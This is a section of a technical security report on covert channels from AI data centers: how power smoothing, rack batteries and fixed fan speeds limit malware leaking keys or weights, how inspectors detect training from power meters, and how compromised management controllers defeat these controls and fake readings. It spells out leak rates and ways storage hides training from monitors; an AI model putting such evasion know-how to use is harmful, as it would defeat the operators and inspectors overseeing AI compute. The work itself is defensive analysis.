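Smoothing fast signals takes very little storage. Flattening a 1,000-watt swing at 10 kilohertz takes 0.025 joules, and a GB300 rack has 65 joules of storage per GPU. It is less clear whether the charge controller can react within tens of microseconds. Jensen and colleagues describe the rack's capacitors as handling changes that last up to 60 milliseconds, but that figure limits how slow a change can be and doesn't show how quickly the controller reacts. In NVIDIA's test, the capacitors removed most of the variation seen by the grid. That is a low standard for security, because removing 90 percent of a swing's amplitude still leaves 1 percent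 of the signal's power.

EasyRider's estimate for the PowerHammer band is based on its passive filter, which reduces a 1,000-hertz variation by a factor of about 1,000. In theory, the filter reduces higher-frequency variations even more. Real inductors and capacitors often work less well at those frequencies, so it's safer to assume a factor of 1,000 until somebody measures the reduction.

The battery circuit should also help, but less than its equation implies. The equation predicts that at 1,000 hertz the circuit would reduce the variation in current by a further factor of about 60,000. That would require the battery's current to match changes in the rack's current almost perfectly. If it were off by 1 percent, 1 percent of the variation would get through at any frequency.

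A site battery does not protect against PowerHammer. Lyu and colleagues' simulated battery performed poorly above 10 hertz, and PowerHammer signals at higher frequencies. The battery would also leave every cable inside the building unprotected.

A rack that meets a grid's limit on power variation could still leak data. Jensen and colleagues designed their prototype to keep variation at frequencies above 2 hertz to less than a ten-thousandth of rated power. For a 100-kilowatt rack, that limit would be 10 watts, about twice the strongest signal in the PowerHammer experiment. The rack's cable would be noisier than a desktop's, but a patient listener could still receive data.

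### What does a 40-decibel cut achieve?

A cut of 40 decibels reduces a signal's power 10,000-fold and the size of its swings 100-fold. According to EasyRider's equation, its battery achieves this cut at about 1.6 hertz. The table applies the Shannon–Hartley formula to each hertz of bandwidth, assuming all noise enters after the filter.

| Signal-to-noise ratio before the cut | Capacity before, bits per second per hertz | Capacity after | Reduction |
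|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6.7 | 3 times |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1.0 | 13 times |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.014 | 460 times |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.00014 | 6,900 times |

The same filter is therefore very effective against a weak signal but nearly useless against a strong one. A thief with a current clamp on the rack's own cable may have a strong signal, as in the first row. At a panel that also feeds many other machines, the signal is much closer to the noise even before filtering.

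Even at the last row's 0.00014 bits per second per hertz, a band 10,000 hertz wide could carry up to 1.4 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about three minutes. This is a theoretical ceiling, and PowerHammer's data rate was far below the ceiling for its own band.

A more realistic estimate starts from the rates that Guri and colleagues achieved. If a filter cuts the signal's power 10,000-fold, the sender can hold each bit 10,000 times as long and deliver the same energy to the receiver, which averages out the noise. These are the resulting times to leak a 256-bit key:

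| Cut in signal power | Desktop's cable | Server's cable | Building's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 40 decibels | 43 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 60 decibels (EasyRider's passive filter at 1,000 hertz) | 3 days | 30 days | 10 months |

A rack filter that achieved 60 decibels at these frequencies would be a strong defense against PowerHammer in its original form. Even the weakest result in the table would protect source code, because a megabyte of it is about 31,000 times as long as a key.

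These calculations depend on where the noise enters. Other servers in the same rack draw power through the same storage, so the storage reduces their noise along with the signal and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The storage helps hide the signal only among noise it doesn't reduce, which comes from other racks on a shared cable, the storage unit's own electronics, and the meter.

Without that later noise, EasyRider would hide nothing at all. An observer who knew its constant β could reverse its equation:

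P_rack = P_grid + (1/β) × dP_grid/dt

In the previous section's example, a rack dropped from 10 kilowatts to 2, and the power drawn from the grid began to fall at 800 watts per second. With β at 0.1 per second, the observer can calculate the rack's true power from the first moments of the decline as 10,000 − 10 × 800 = 2,000 watts. Measurement errors limit this method because the calculation multiplies any error in the slope by ten.

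### Does a bigger battery stop slow signals?

Malware could signal at much lower frequencies than PowerHammer does, for example by running a heavy load for 50 seconds to send a 1 and a light load for 50 seconds to send a 0. Alternating 1s and 0s would make the power draw swing at 0.01 hertz, and EasyRider lets 85 percent of that swing through. Sending a 256-bit key would take about 3.6 hours, similar to the estimate for malware that signals by heating a chip behind a locked fan curve.

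A larger battery can force the sender to go even slower. Researchers have calculated the size of this effect for houses, where a battery can help hide residents' activity from a smart meter that reports electricity use. *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel* (Arrieta and Esnaola, 2017) proves results that hold for any pattern of use.

Suppose the battery stores E joules and the load can vary between zero and P watts. The battery could then run the full load by itself for E/P seconds. Arrieta and Esnaola divide time into blocks of about this length. In each block, the house draws either nothing from the grid or full power, and the battery covers the difference. Someone watching the meter learns one yes-or-no fact per block, so the leak is at most

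1 bit per E/P seconds

Doubling the battery halves the limit. The limit never reaches zero, and each additional kilowatt-hour brings less benefit than the one before.

Their other main result covers the worst-case load, which stays at either zero or full power for slightly longer than E/P. The battery can't supply full power for that long, nor can it absorb full power from the grid for that long when the load is zero. The total drawn from the grid therefore reveals whether the load was at zero or full power, however the battery is controlled. Arrieta and Esnaola were writing about household privacy, but malware would produce exactly this load to send a message.

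Applied to data centers, this result gives a rate that malware could always achieve if it controlled the whole power swing and the receiver could measure the smoothed power accurately.

| Store | Energy and largest swing | E/P | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 capacitors | 65 joules and 1,000 watts per GPU | 0.065 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Vera Rubin capacitors | 400 joules and 1,260 watts per GPU | 0.32 seconds | 81 seconds |
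| EasyRider prototype | 27 million joules and 10 kilowatts | 45 minutes | 8 days |

No firmware change could let the capacitors alone hide a key transmitted by such a sender for more than a minute or two. The GPUs' power floor would help by shrinking the swing in power. If the swing were a tenth as large, the same capacitors could hide the signal for ten times as long.

At its present settings, the EasyRider battery uses less than 1 percent of its capacity to smooth power for the grid. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 per second would let through only 1.6 percent of a 0.01-hertz swing, instead of 85 percent. The battery would then absorb 10 million joules after a full 10-kilowatt drop, which it could hold if it started half full. These deeper cycles would age the battery faster.

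Arrieta and Esnaola's method would be hard to use in a data center because it relies on knowing the load in advance. Without that knowledge, a controller could draw nothing during the next block if the battery is at least half full, and full power otherwise. This works if the blocks are half as long, which doubles the maximum leak. For the EasyRider prototype, leaking a key would still take at least four days. The utility would strongly object to a cluster that switched between zero and full power every 20 minutes or so, so the operator would need a gentler version.

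The best household methods also use randomness. Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, give the example of a house that randomly uses either zero or one unit of energy at each step and has a battery that holds one unit. A fixed rule might be to charge whenever the battery is empty and discharge whenever it is full. An observer who knows the rule can work out the battery's charge from the meter readings, and from that the household's use, so almost everything leaks. If the controller instead flips a coin whenever it has a choice, the leak falls by half.

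The same analysis also covers a load that is equally likely to take any value up to its maximum. If the battery holds B times the most the house can use in one step, a random method leaks 0.72/B bits per step. Here too, doubling the battery's capacity halves the leak. EasyRider follows a fixed equation, so adding some randomness to its battery current could help it hide data, but this would use some capacity and make the grid's power slightly less smooth.

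High average power also limits the sender. In Arrieta and Esnaola's model, the leak is greatest when the load averages half its maximum. When the load averages 90 percent of its maximum, the leak is slightly less than half as large, because the sender can use few low-power periods. Operators want their GPUs busy anyway, and an alarm for unexplained drops in average power would keep malware from lowering the average to leak more.

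An energy source that the observer can't measure also helps. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2017) found in *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* that leakage falls as the house has more renewable energy available, although getting the full benefit requires a larger battery. Generators at a data center might similarly reduce what an observer can learn from a current clamp on the utility line.

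### Can an outside meter still tell what the cluster is doing?

Smoothing also affects side channels, which some people want to preserve. For example, inspectors enforcing an international agreement on AI might use a data center's power draw to check whether it is training a model. Two 2026 studies tested this idea, one of them using only simulated power. Both concern side channels, so neither measures how fast malware could send data.

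Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, while always guessing the most common class would have been right 55 percent of the time. They used 930 recordings of a single H200 running 17 open AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

Almost all of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and the phases of training differed most below 200 hertz. Accuracy was still 95 percent at 38,000 samples per second, a lower rate than the laptop audio input used in the PowerHammer experiment, so cheap equipment would probably be enough.

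Their probe was on the GPU's own cable, where rack storage has no effect. On the grid side of an EasyRider unit, the equation predicts that a 34-hertz variation, the slowest their probe could detect, would shrink about 2,000-fold before the passive filter weakened it further. Shrinking alone wouldn't defeat the classifier, which doesn't use the signal's absolute size, but noise from other equipment could easily mask what was left.

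GPU smoothing might make training harder to recognize, even in measurements at the GPU's cable, by filling in the power dip that identifies it. Gargiulo and Kulp's results come from the H200, which is older than the smoothing feature, so they can't show whether this happens.

An inspector is more likely to have a slow meter on the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their model, one large training job uses 90 percent of peak power, with eight smaller jobs in the background. The large job's power rises and falls 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. For comparison, they replaced the large job with inference, which has no steady rhythm.

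Their detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds the strongest frequencies in each. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece, even if it drifts slowly as training speeds up or slows down. The detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of inference runs. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4 hertz.

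The detector needs a reasonably fast meter. Detection stayed high with two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, or with readings averaged over a full second, the detector caught only about a third of training runs. An operator who shares power data with a utility could reveal much less by reporting averages over longer periods, though this wouldn't stop anyone who installed their own meter.

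Kimpson and colleagues also studied filtering between the GPUs and the meter. Filters that block fast changes weakened the training signal relative to the meter's noise, but they didn't run the detector behind those filters. They ran it behind a filter that removes a narrow band of frequencies. Removing half the signal near the training rhythm barely changed detection, while removing 90 to 100 percent of it at 1 to 1.2 hertz reduced detection to between 45 and 63 percent.

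Rack storage weakens a much wider band of frequencies, which harms detection less than the same cut in a narrow band. The detector compares the training rhythm with the other variation around it, and storage shrinks both. In the simulation, that other variation had about 1,000 times the power of the meter's noise, so a filter could weaken everything by 30 decibels before the meter's noise became important. If every rack had an EasyRider unit, the batteries would cut a 0.5-hertz rhythm by 30 decibels and a 1-hertz rhythm by 36. Training would then be near the limit of what the simulated meter could detect, though a more precise meter might still find it.

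GPU smoothing would probably hide less. In the model, power drops by about 30 percent during each exchange of results. A 90 percent floor would reduce the drop to about 10 percent and cut the signal's power roughly ninefold, or 10 decibels.

Enough storage would flatten the load completely, so the building's meter would show no sign of the training. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate this case, but they point out that an operator might install such storage purely to benefit the grid. An inspector could put a meter between the storage and the GPUs, where the power still varies. Measuring the storage itself would also work, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, though, the inspector needs access much closer to the chips.

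A thief could use the same two positions, so an operator relying on rack storage for secrecy has to guard both the cables on the GPU side and the battery's own connections. Readings of the battery's current also need protection, because they contain the variation that the battery removes from the grid's side. EasyRider's software reads the battery's current and charge to keep the battery near half full, and anyone who could copy detailed current readings from that system could get the variation without a clamp.

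## What happens to these controls if the management controller is compromised?

If an attacker takes over the BMC, every setting that the BMC enforces can fail, including the fan lock, and the operator can no longer trust the readings that would reveal the failure. Parts that no software controls, such as passive filters and tape over the lights, keep working. BMC flaws turn up often enough that an operator needs a way to check the settings without going through the BMC.

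### What an attacker gains with the BMC

Malware on the baseboard management controller (BMC) can change the fan speed even when the host is locked out of changing it, which makes the 43-second leak of a 256-bit key possible again. It can also leak a key to a camera within seconds by blinking the server's identification light. The BMC runs whenever the server is plugged in, so the light could blink even with the server switched off.

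The BMC can often change processor power as well. In the security talk *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) found that six manufacturers ship a BMC command that can change the power, frequency and thermal limits of AMD processors. Their firmware lists this command at the same privilege level as reading a sensor, although Moore notes that a device may enforce a stricter level. An IPMI account meant only for monitoring might therefore be able to change a processor's power draw.

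An attacker has to obtain a key before leaking it, and a compromised BMC can also help with that. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers got from a BMC into the server's operating system without a password for it. They also switched off Secure Boot, which is supposed to let a server start only approved software. This access would not expose a key stored in a secure element that the host can't read, as in the SL5 draft.

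Finally, a compromised BMC can report false readings. Operators normally get a fan's speed from the BMC, so malware there could keep reporting 9,000 rpm whatever the fan was doing. Nobody seems to have documented an attack that faked fan readings, but iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE's BMCs in 2021, faked firmware upgrades. When an administrator tried to install one, the malware simulated the installation and remained in place. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't remove such malware either, because the BMC keeps its firmware in separate memory.

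### Which controls survive?

The table assumes that the attacker has full control of one server's BMC.

| Control | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fan speed | No | The BMC sets the speed and reports it |
| Identification light held off | No | The BMC switches it |
| Block on IPMI commands from the host | No | The BMC enforces it |
| Processor frequency and idle states set at startup | No | The BMC can change startup settings |
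| GPU clock lock, power limit and smoothing | Probably not | The BMC can set some of these out-of-band and may reach the rest by taking over the host |
| Range of power limits that a GPU accepts | Yes, if the GPU's firmware is intact | The GPU enforces the range itself |
| Capacitors in the power shelf | Probably | It depends on who can send commands to their charge controller |
| EasyRider's passive filter and fixed β | Yes | No software can change them |
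| Tape over the lights | Yes | Only a person can remove it |

A setting that stays locked until the next restart, such as the one that adds noise to Intel's energy counters, resists malware on the host. It is weaker against a compromised BMC, which can restart the server at any time and change what the server runs as it starts.

Moore found that 17 of 19 manufacturers include a BMC command for reaching other parts over the server's internal wiring, and those parts can include power supplies. A rack's power shelf sits outside the servers, so it may not be reachable this way. Before relying on the shelf, the buyer should ask whether anything on the management network can change the charge controller's settings or replace its firmware.

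Locks outside the management controller can also have flaws. Those described as "in hardware" are often implemented in a smaller chip's firmware. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* reported that debug modes in a microcontroller on NVIDIA's B300 systems could override locks. The severity was low, and NVIDIA has a patch.

### The record of BMC flaws

The flaw most relevant to an air-gapped machine is also one of the oldest. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) disclosed that two BMC chips made by ASPEED let the host read and write the BMC's memory. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalog.) Malware with root on the host could do this without a BMC password or IPMI commands, so a policy like Intel's "Deny All" wouldn't have stopped it. Firmware can switch off the connections responsible, but Moore says manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years. The severity in the table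 below comes from *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* said the company was working with ASPEED on fixes.

Attackers have used a more recent flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which lets someone bypass the login of AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. Eclypsium, the security firm that found the flaw, says MegaRAC is in servers from AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Supermicro and others. On June 25, 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its catalog of flaws with evidence of active exploitation (CISA, 2025). It was the first BMC flaw in that catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of July 16 to apply the maker's mitigations or stop using the product. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* places the flaw in the Redfish Host Interface, which connects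 a server to its own BMC, so it still matters on air-gapped servers.

GPU servers have had similar trouble. NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems have a second management controller on the GPU side, the HMC, which probably passes power settings to the GPUs. GCVE (2025) describes a flaw that let someone with administrator access to the BMC gain it on the HMC as well. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced an update that September, and the flaw's database entry, *CVE-2025-23337*, lists no known exploitation.

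Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of September 2025 covers two flaws that let an altered firmware file pass the signature check, and a second *Vulnerability Disclosure* covers two similar flaws. In 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, found a flaw in the BMC's email settings, which Supermicro reported in a third *Vulnerability Disclosure*. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-3820 in Vulners' *CVE-2026-3820 Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability*. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) lists one more flaw. Supermicro said in the three disclosures that it knew of no malicious use.

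Attackers can also reach BMCs through the software that manages many of them at once. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reported 14 flaws in an NVIDIA program for running fleets of servers, the worst of them a login built into the code. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, an open-source program for setting up servers, that let some users send commands to a BMC without the proper permission.

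| Flaw | Product | Severity (out of 10) | Access needed | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-6260 | ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500 chips | 9.8 | Root on the host | Firmware can close it | INCIBE |
| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI MegaRAC SPx | 10.0 | No login | Maker's mitigations available | Censys |
| CVE-2025-7937, CVE-2025-6198 | Many Supermicro boards | 7.2 each | BMC administrator | Patched, then bypassed | Supermicro |
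| CVE-2025-23337 | NVIDIA GB200 (firmware 1.2), GB300 (0.8), B300 (0.6) | 6.7 | BMC administrator | Patched | *CVE-2025-23337* |
| CVE-2025-12006, CVE-2025-12007 | Many Supermicro boards | 7.2 each | BMC administrator | Patched January 2026 | Supermicro |
| CVE-2026-3820 | Some Supermicro boards | 7.2 | BMC administrator | Patched | Supermicro |
| CVE-2026-3821 | Supermicro boards | 8.8 | BMC account | Needs a firmware update | Thomas-Krenn |
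| CVE-2026-65113 | NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller up to 1.9 | 9.8 | Network access | Fixed in 2.0 | Security NEXT |

The flaws in four rows require BMC administrator rights to exploit. If the local IPMI connection is open, root on the host also has those rights, and Moore points out that it can create its own BMC account. Malware running as root on such a server can therefore exploit these flaws.

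Moore's team at runZero spent a month using language models to search 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers, and confirmed 123 more flaws, 23 of them high or critical. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws do not. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected families, including OpenBMC, AMI, Supermicro, Dell and HPE, but omits details while manufacturers prepare fixes. In September 2026, todb (2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, in a post also called *Lights Out*, that allow someone to bypass its login or gain extra privileges. These flaws matter here because large cloud companies use OpenBMC and NVIDIA builds on it.

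### What do signatures and attestation prove?

The usual defense starts with signed firmware. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the BMC checks the signature before installing the file. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the code, but the code may still have flaws. The signature also doesn't cover settings such as fan speed, which an administrator can change without changing the code.

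The check itself can also be wrong. Supermicro's check relied on information inside the file it was checking, and fixing this took three attempts. Supermicro patched the original flaw in January 2025, but researchers at the security firm Binarly got around that patch and the next one. After the third patch, in January 2026, Ivanov (2026) reviewed the new code for two boards in *Have you patched?* and concluded that the problem was fixed, with two reservations. Supermicro was still using the same signing key, so old, flawed firmware still had valid signatures, although other checks prevented anyone from installing it. On one board, the new check ran inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with root on the BMC might be able to bypass it.

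A hardware root of trust moves the first check into permanent code on a chip, which an attacker can't rewrite. At every start, this code checks the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next, and so on. If this works, a BMC won't start with altered firmware, even if an attacker has managed to write it to the BMC's memory. However, Ivanov (2025) found that one of the 2025 flaws also bypassed Supermicro's root of trust.

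Even a sound chain of trust covers only what its designer included in it. Moore describes BMCs from one manufacturer that accepted an unsigned backup of their own settings. An attacker could use the backup to plant code that ran at every start and survived a reset, and the firmware would still have passed a signature check.

Attestation lets another computer check which firmware the BMC is running. As the BMC starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware. The operator's computer later sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the fingerprints and the number with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the operator's computer compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. The random number prevents malware from replaying an answer signed before the infection. This check is far more reliable than the version the BMC reports, which iLOBleed could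 fake.

But attestation normally describes the BMC as it was when it last started. If an attacker then exploits a flaw in the approved firmware and works only in memory, the fingerprints stay the same. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware and no sign of several standard protections against this kind of attack. AMI has since patched the flaws. Restarting the BMC clears malware that exists only in memory, so attestation is more useful if the operator restarts the BMC immediately before each check. The operator could also ask the manufacturer to fingerprint the settings along with the code. Otherwise, a BMC running genuine firmware could pass the check with its fan lock switched off.

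### Closing the ways in

A separate management network limits which machines can talk to the BMC. In May 2026, a scan of the internet found 36,872 addresses that answered IPMI, two-thirds of which would give a stranger data for guessing a password offline. According to btw.media, two of the exposed machines belonged to a GPU provider and used passwords in the factory format. Air-gapping a cluster keeps its BMCs off the internet, but they may still be badly configured. Moore also measured 130,448 devices on companies' internal networks. Counting the new flaws, an attacker could have broken into 29 percent of them without a login, compared with 23 percent of those on the internet, which suggests that people take less care with machines they think nobody can reach.

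The separation may also be less complete than the network diagram shows. Some BMCs have their own network port, while others share the server's. On many servers an IPMI command switches between the two, so an operator has to check the setting on each machine as well as the cabling. A management network also doesn't stop malware on the host from reaching the BMC from inside the server.

For a cluster whose jobs might be hostile, closing the host's route to the BMC is the more important step. Moore notes that some companies renting out whole servers already block IPMI commands. That leaves at least three other routes, depending on the server: the ASPEED memory connections, the Redfish Host Interface, and HPE's internal connection, which treats root on the host as an administrator. An operator can test the result by logging in as root on a spare server and trying to read anything from the BMC.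 If every attempt fails, the known routes are closed, but there could still be an unknown flaw in a connection that physically exists.

### When the reported and measured fan speeds disagree

An operator could reasonably argue that a compromised management controller matters little for fan control if independent sensors can check the fan settings.

Suppose the BMC reports that a seven-blade fan is turning at a steady 9,000 rpm. Its tone should be 7 × 9,000 / 60 = 1,050 hertz, by the formula given earlier. But a microphone near the server, connected to a separate recorder, picks up a tone that switches every few seconds between 1,050 and 1,260 hertz. The higher tone corresponds to 1,260 × 60 / 7 = 10,800 rpm, so the fan is repeatedly speeding up by 20 percent while the BMC reports no change.

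An innocent mistake could explain some disagreements. If the operator had the wrong number of blades, every calculated speed would be off by the same ratio, but that wouldn't make the tone switch. Measurement error is too small to be the cause, at about two hertz in Guri and colleagues' recordings, or 17 rpm for this fan. The BMC's display might be stuck on an old value, or the microphone might be picking up the server next door. The operator can check both possibilities by reading the fan's speed directly.

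Most server fans produce two electrical pulses per turn, so one running at 9,000 rpm should produce 300 pulses a second, and 360 at 10,800 rpm. A small recorder attached to the fan's tachometer wire, which carries these pulses, can time them without relying on the management controller (BMC). It would also detect the 1 percent speed steps that Li and colleagues' radar could detect, because a step up from 9,000 rpm would shorten the gap between pulses from 3.33 to 3.30 milliseconds. The BMC reads the same wire, so the recorder needs a circuit that prevents a compromised BMC from sending it false pulses. In a noisy hall with thousands of fans, this is far more practical than a microphone.

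Choosing an alarm threshold is harder than measuring fan speed. Li and colleagues put ordinary errors in fan speed at around 10 percent, so an alarm set at 1 percent could go off constantly. A repeated pattern is easier to recognize than a single deviation, because wear makes a fan's speed drift but would not make it keep jumping between the same two speeds.

The recorder also has to run continuously. The fastest method sends a key in 43 seconds, so 24 spot checks at random moments in a day would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching the transmission. Even a continuous recorder detects a leak only while it is happening or afterward, but the operator can then replace the leaked key.

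### What can an outside power meter check?

A power meter is less conclusive because power is supposed to change with the workload, but it can check a power floor. In a rack with 72 GPUs, each with a maximum of 1,000 watts and a floor of 65 percent, the GPUs should never draw less than 72 × 650 watts, or 46.8 kilowatts, while a job is running. If the BMCs report that smoothing is on and the meter shows 30 kilowatts in the middle of a job, the reports are wrong.

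The same meter could easily miss one compromised GPU. If malware switched off smoothing on a single GPU and its power fell from 650 watts to 150, the rack's total would fall by half a kilowatt. Together, the other 71 GPUs can vary by almost 25 kilowatts within their allowed limits. To check individual GPUs, the operator would need a meter for each server or even each GPU.

This meter, like the inspector's meter described earlier, must be on the GPU side of any rack storage. The meter, the fan recorders and their cables must stay inside the guarded area, and their data must stay behind the air gap.

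Neither sensor can check a setting that has no visible effect. For example, a meter can't show that root on the host is unable to change the power limit. It can only show that nobody has abused it in a way that stands out.

### Fixing settings in hardware

An operator can avoid much of this checking by removing the BMC's control of the setting. Many server fans run at full speed if nothing is connected to their control wire. The BMC can't control a fan wired this way, but it can still read the fan's speed and report a failure. Covering the lights and setting EasyRider's β with physical parts, as described earlier, protect against a compromised BMC in the same way.

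If the fans are fixed at full speed, they can't run slower and more quietly when the servers are idle or a technician is working beside them. Fixing them at a lower speed has a bigger drawback: the BMC can't speed up the remaining fans when one fails, so the server would have to slow down or shut down. Without an identification light, technicians have to rely on labels and an accurate map of the racks, which seems a minor drawback.

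Locking the BMC's firmware is a harder choice. Some boards could have a physical switch that blocks all writes to the firmware's memory. This would stop malware from installing itself permanently, but it would also stop the operator from installing patches remotely. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with eight in each server has 1,250 servers, so a technician who spent ten minutes on each would need about 208 hours per update. Supermicro released BMC fixes five times between January 2025 and July 2026. A cluster that needed all five would take roughly 1,000 hours to update, and delaying the fixes would leave known flaws in place.

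A sensible compromise is to keep the switch locked while the cluster holds secrets and unlock it only during planned maintenance, after removing keys and weights from the servers. The operator can then patch many servers at once, restart their BMCs, run attestation and lock them again. This delays each patch by weeks or months, which is easier to accept if the host cannot reach the BMC.

Even with the fans wired and the lights covered, the BMC can still switch the server on and off, which an outsider could see in the power draw. If each restart took ten minutes and carried one bit, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 43 hours. The restarts would also repeatedly crash the training job, so somebody would inspect the server long before the whole key leaked.

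## What do the controls cost in synchronous training?

Controls that slow the GPUs cost far more than controls that only use extra electricity. On a 100-megawatt cluster, losing 1 percent of training throughput costs about as much as using 7.5 percent more electricity, because GPUs are expensive. Fixing the fan speed is therefore cheap on liquid-cooled racks, while pinning or randomizing the clocks can be expensive. Power smoothing and rack storage have costs in between, but many large operators will have to pay for them anyway to satisfy the utility.

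Few of the available figures come from training on a whole cluster. Below, "measured" figures come from running hardware, "simulated" figures from a computer model, and "calculated" figures from arithmetic on other figures.

### What does a fixed fan speed cost?

A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, according to Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*. Doubling the speed moves twice as much air against four times the pressure, which takes eight times the power:

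P₂ / P₁ = (R₂ / R₁)³

Going from 60 to 100 percent of full speed multiplies fan power by (100/60)³, or about 4.6.

How much locking the fans at full speed adds to the electricity bill depends on how much power they already use. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) reports that fans used about 6 percent of server power on machines with NVIDIA's older A40 and A100 GPUs. If those fans were turning at 60 percent of full speed, locking them at 100 percent would add about 22 percent to the server's power, compared with about 6 percent if they were already at 80 percent.

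The evidence for newer air-cooled servers is indirect. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each, one air-cooled with eight fans and one liquid-cooled with four fans. While fine-tuning five language models, the air-cooled server drew 6.3 kilowatts on average and the liquid-cooled one drew 5.2. The GPUs accounted for only about 160 watts of the difference. The remaining 1,010 watts were 16 percent of the air-cooled server's power.

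Fans probably explain much of that, but the servers also had different processors, and nobody metered the fans separately. In one test with a video model, the parts other than the GPUs drew 30 watts less in the air-cooled server, despite its extra fans. The 16 percent is therefore a poor estimate of fan power, and the 6 percent Afzal and colleagues measured is safer.

Liquid-cooled racks use much less power for fans. Ardestani and colleagues' power plan for Meta's GB200 cluster allots 289 watts to the fans in each rack, or 0.5 percent of the roughly 56 kilowatts the rack draws. Even multiplying the fan power by 4.6 would add only 1.9 percent to the rack's power. Meta's building has no chilled water for the racks, so separate cabinets beside them cool the liquid with air, using another 1,585 watts per rack. The fans in those cabinets also respond to the GPUs' heat, so an operator would have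 to fix their speed too. This should add at most 2.8 percent, since the 1,585 watts is presumably an allowance for a heavily loaded rack.

In a training cluster, the controls would normally add less power than these extremes. Its GPUs are busy most of the time, so its fans already run close to the speed they need at full load. If they average 75 percent of full speed and the operator locks them at 80 percent, fan power rises by 21 percent. That adds 1.3 percent to the power of an air-cooled server and 0.1 percent to that of a liquid-cooled rack.

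Faster fans don't slow training and may speed it up slightly by keeping the GPUs cooler. In a stress test by Latif and colleagues, liquid-cooled GPUs stayed at 41 to 50°C and did 17 percent more calculations per second than air-cooled ones, which ran at 54 to 72°C. But in real training, the liquid-cooled server finished only 1.4 percent sooner on average, so the benefit of extra airflow is unlikely to cover its cost. Locking the fans at high speed in firmware requires no new equipment, but it probably wears them out sooner.

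### How much speed does a lower clock or power limit cost?

A power limit doesn't slow a GPU that is drawing less power than the limit. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a test of AI agents running on Blackwell GPUs. When the model handled one request at a time, it produced about 48 tokens (pieces of text) per second with any limit from 400 to 600 watts, because the GPU spent most of its time waiting for memory. At 300 watts, the model ran 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token.

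Training does more heavy calculation than inference. Most of that calculation is large matrix multiplication, which slows down over a wider range of power limits. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 raised performance by about 10 percent on the H100 and H200. Lowering the limit from 700 to 500 watts would therefore reduce speed by about 17 percent and power by up to 29 percent. The H200 was slightly slower than the H100 at the same limit because its memory used more of the allowed power.

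A whole training step loses less than a matrix multiplication does, since a GPU also spends time on memory transfers and exchanges of results. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200's memory was as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, though 15 percent slower at 800. They simulated large training jobs at several limits:

| Limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | Power saved per GPU |
|---|---|---|
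| 1,200 watts | Baseline | None |
| 1,000 watts | 5 percent slower | 17 percent |
| 900 watts | 12 percent slower | 25 percent |

Meta first planned to limit each GPU to 960 watts. It raised the limit to 1,020 watts once the cluster was running, and performance improved by about 2 to 3 percent. Interpolating between the simulated values gives a gain of about 3.6 percent, so the simulation may slightly overstate how much a lower limit reduces performance.

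A lower power limit can increase total throughput if the operator chooses it before buying the GPUs. Meta estimates that a 150-megawatt site could hold 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts each or 86,000 at 960, and that the larger cluster would train about 11 percent faster. The operator has to buy 16 percent more GPUs to get that gain, so this makes sense only where electricity is harder to obtain than chips.

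Meta also changes its GPUs' power limits during operation. A program called Dimmer checks the power in each part of the building every second and lowers the limits when a seven-second average gets close to what the wiring can carry. This lets Meta run the GPUs closer to the site's capacity the rest of the time, which raises throughput by about 2 percent. An operator who fixed every limit for security would lose that gain.

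### Does a pinned clock save energy?

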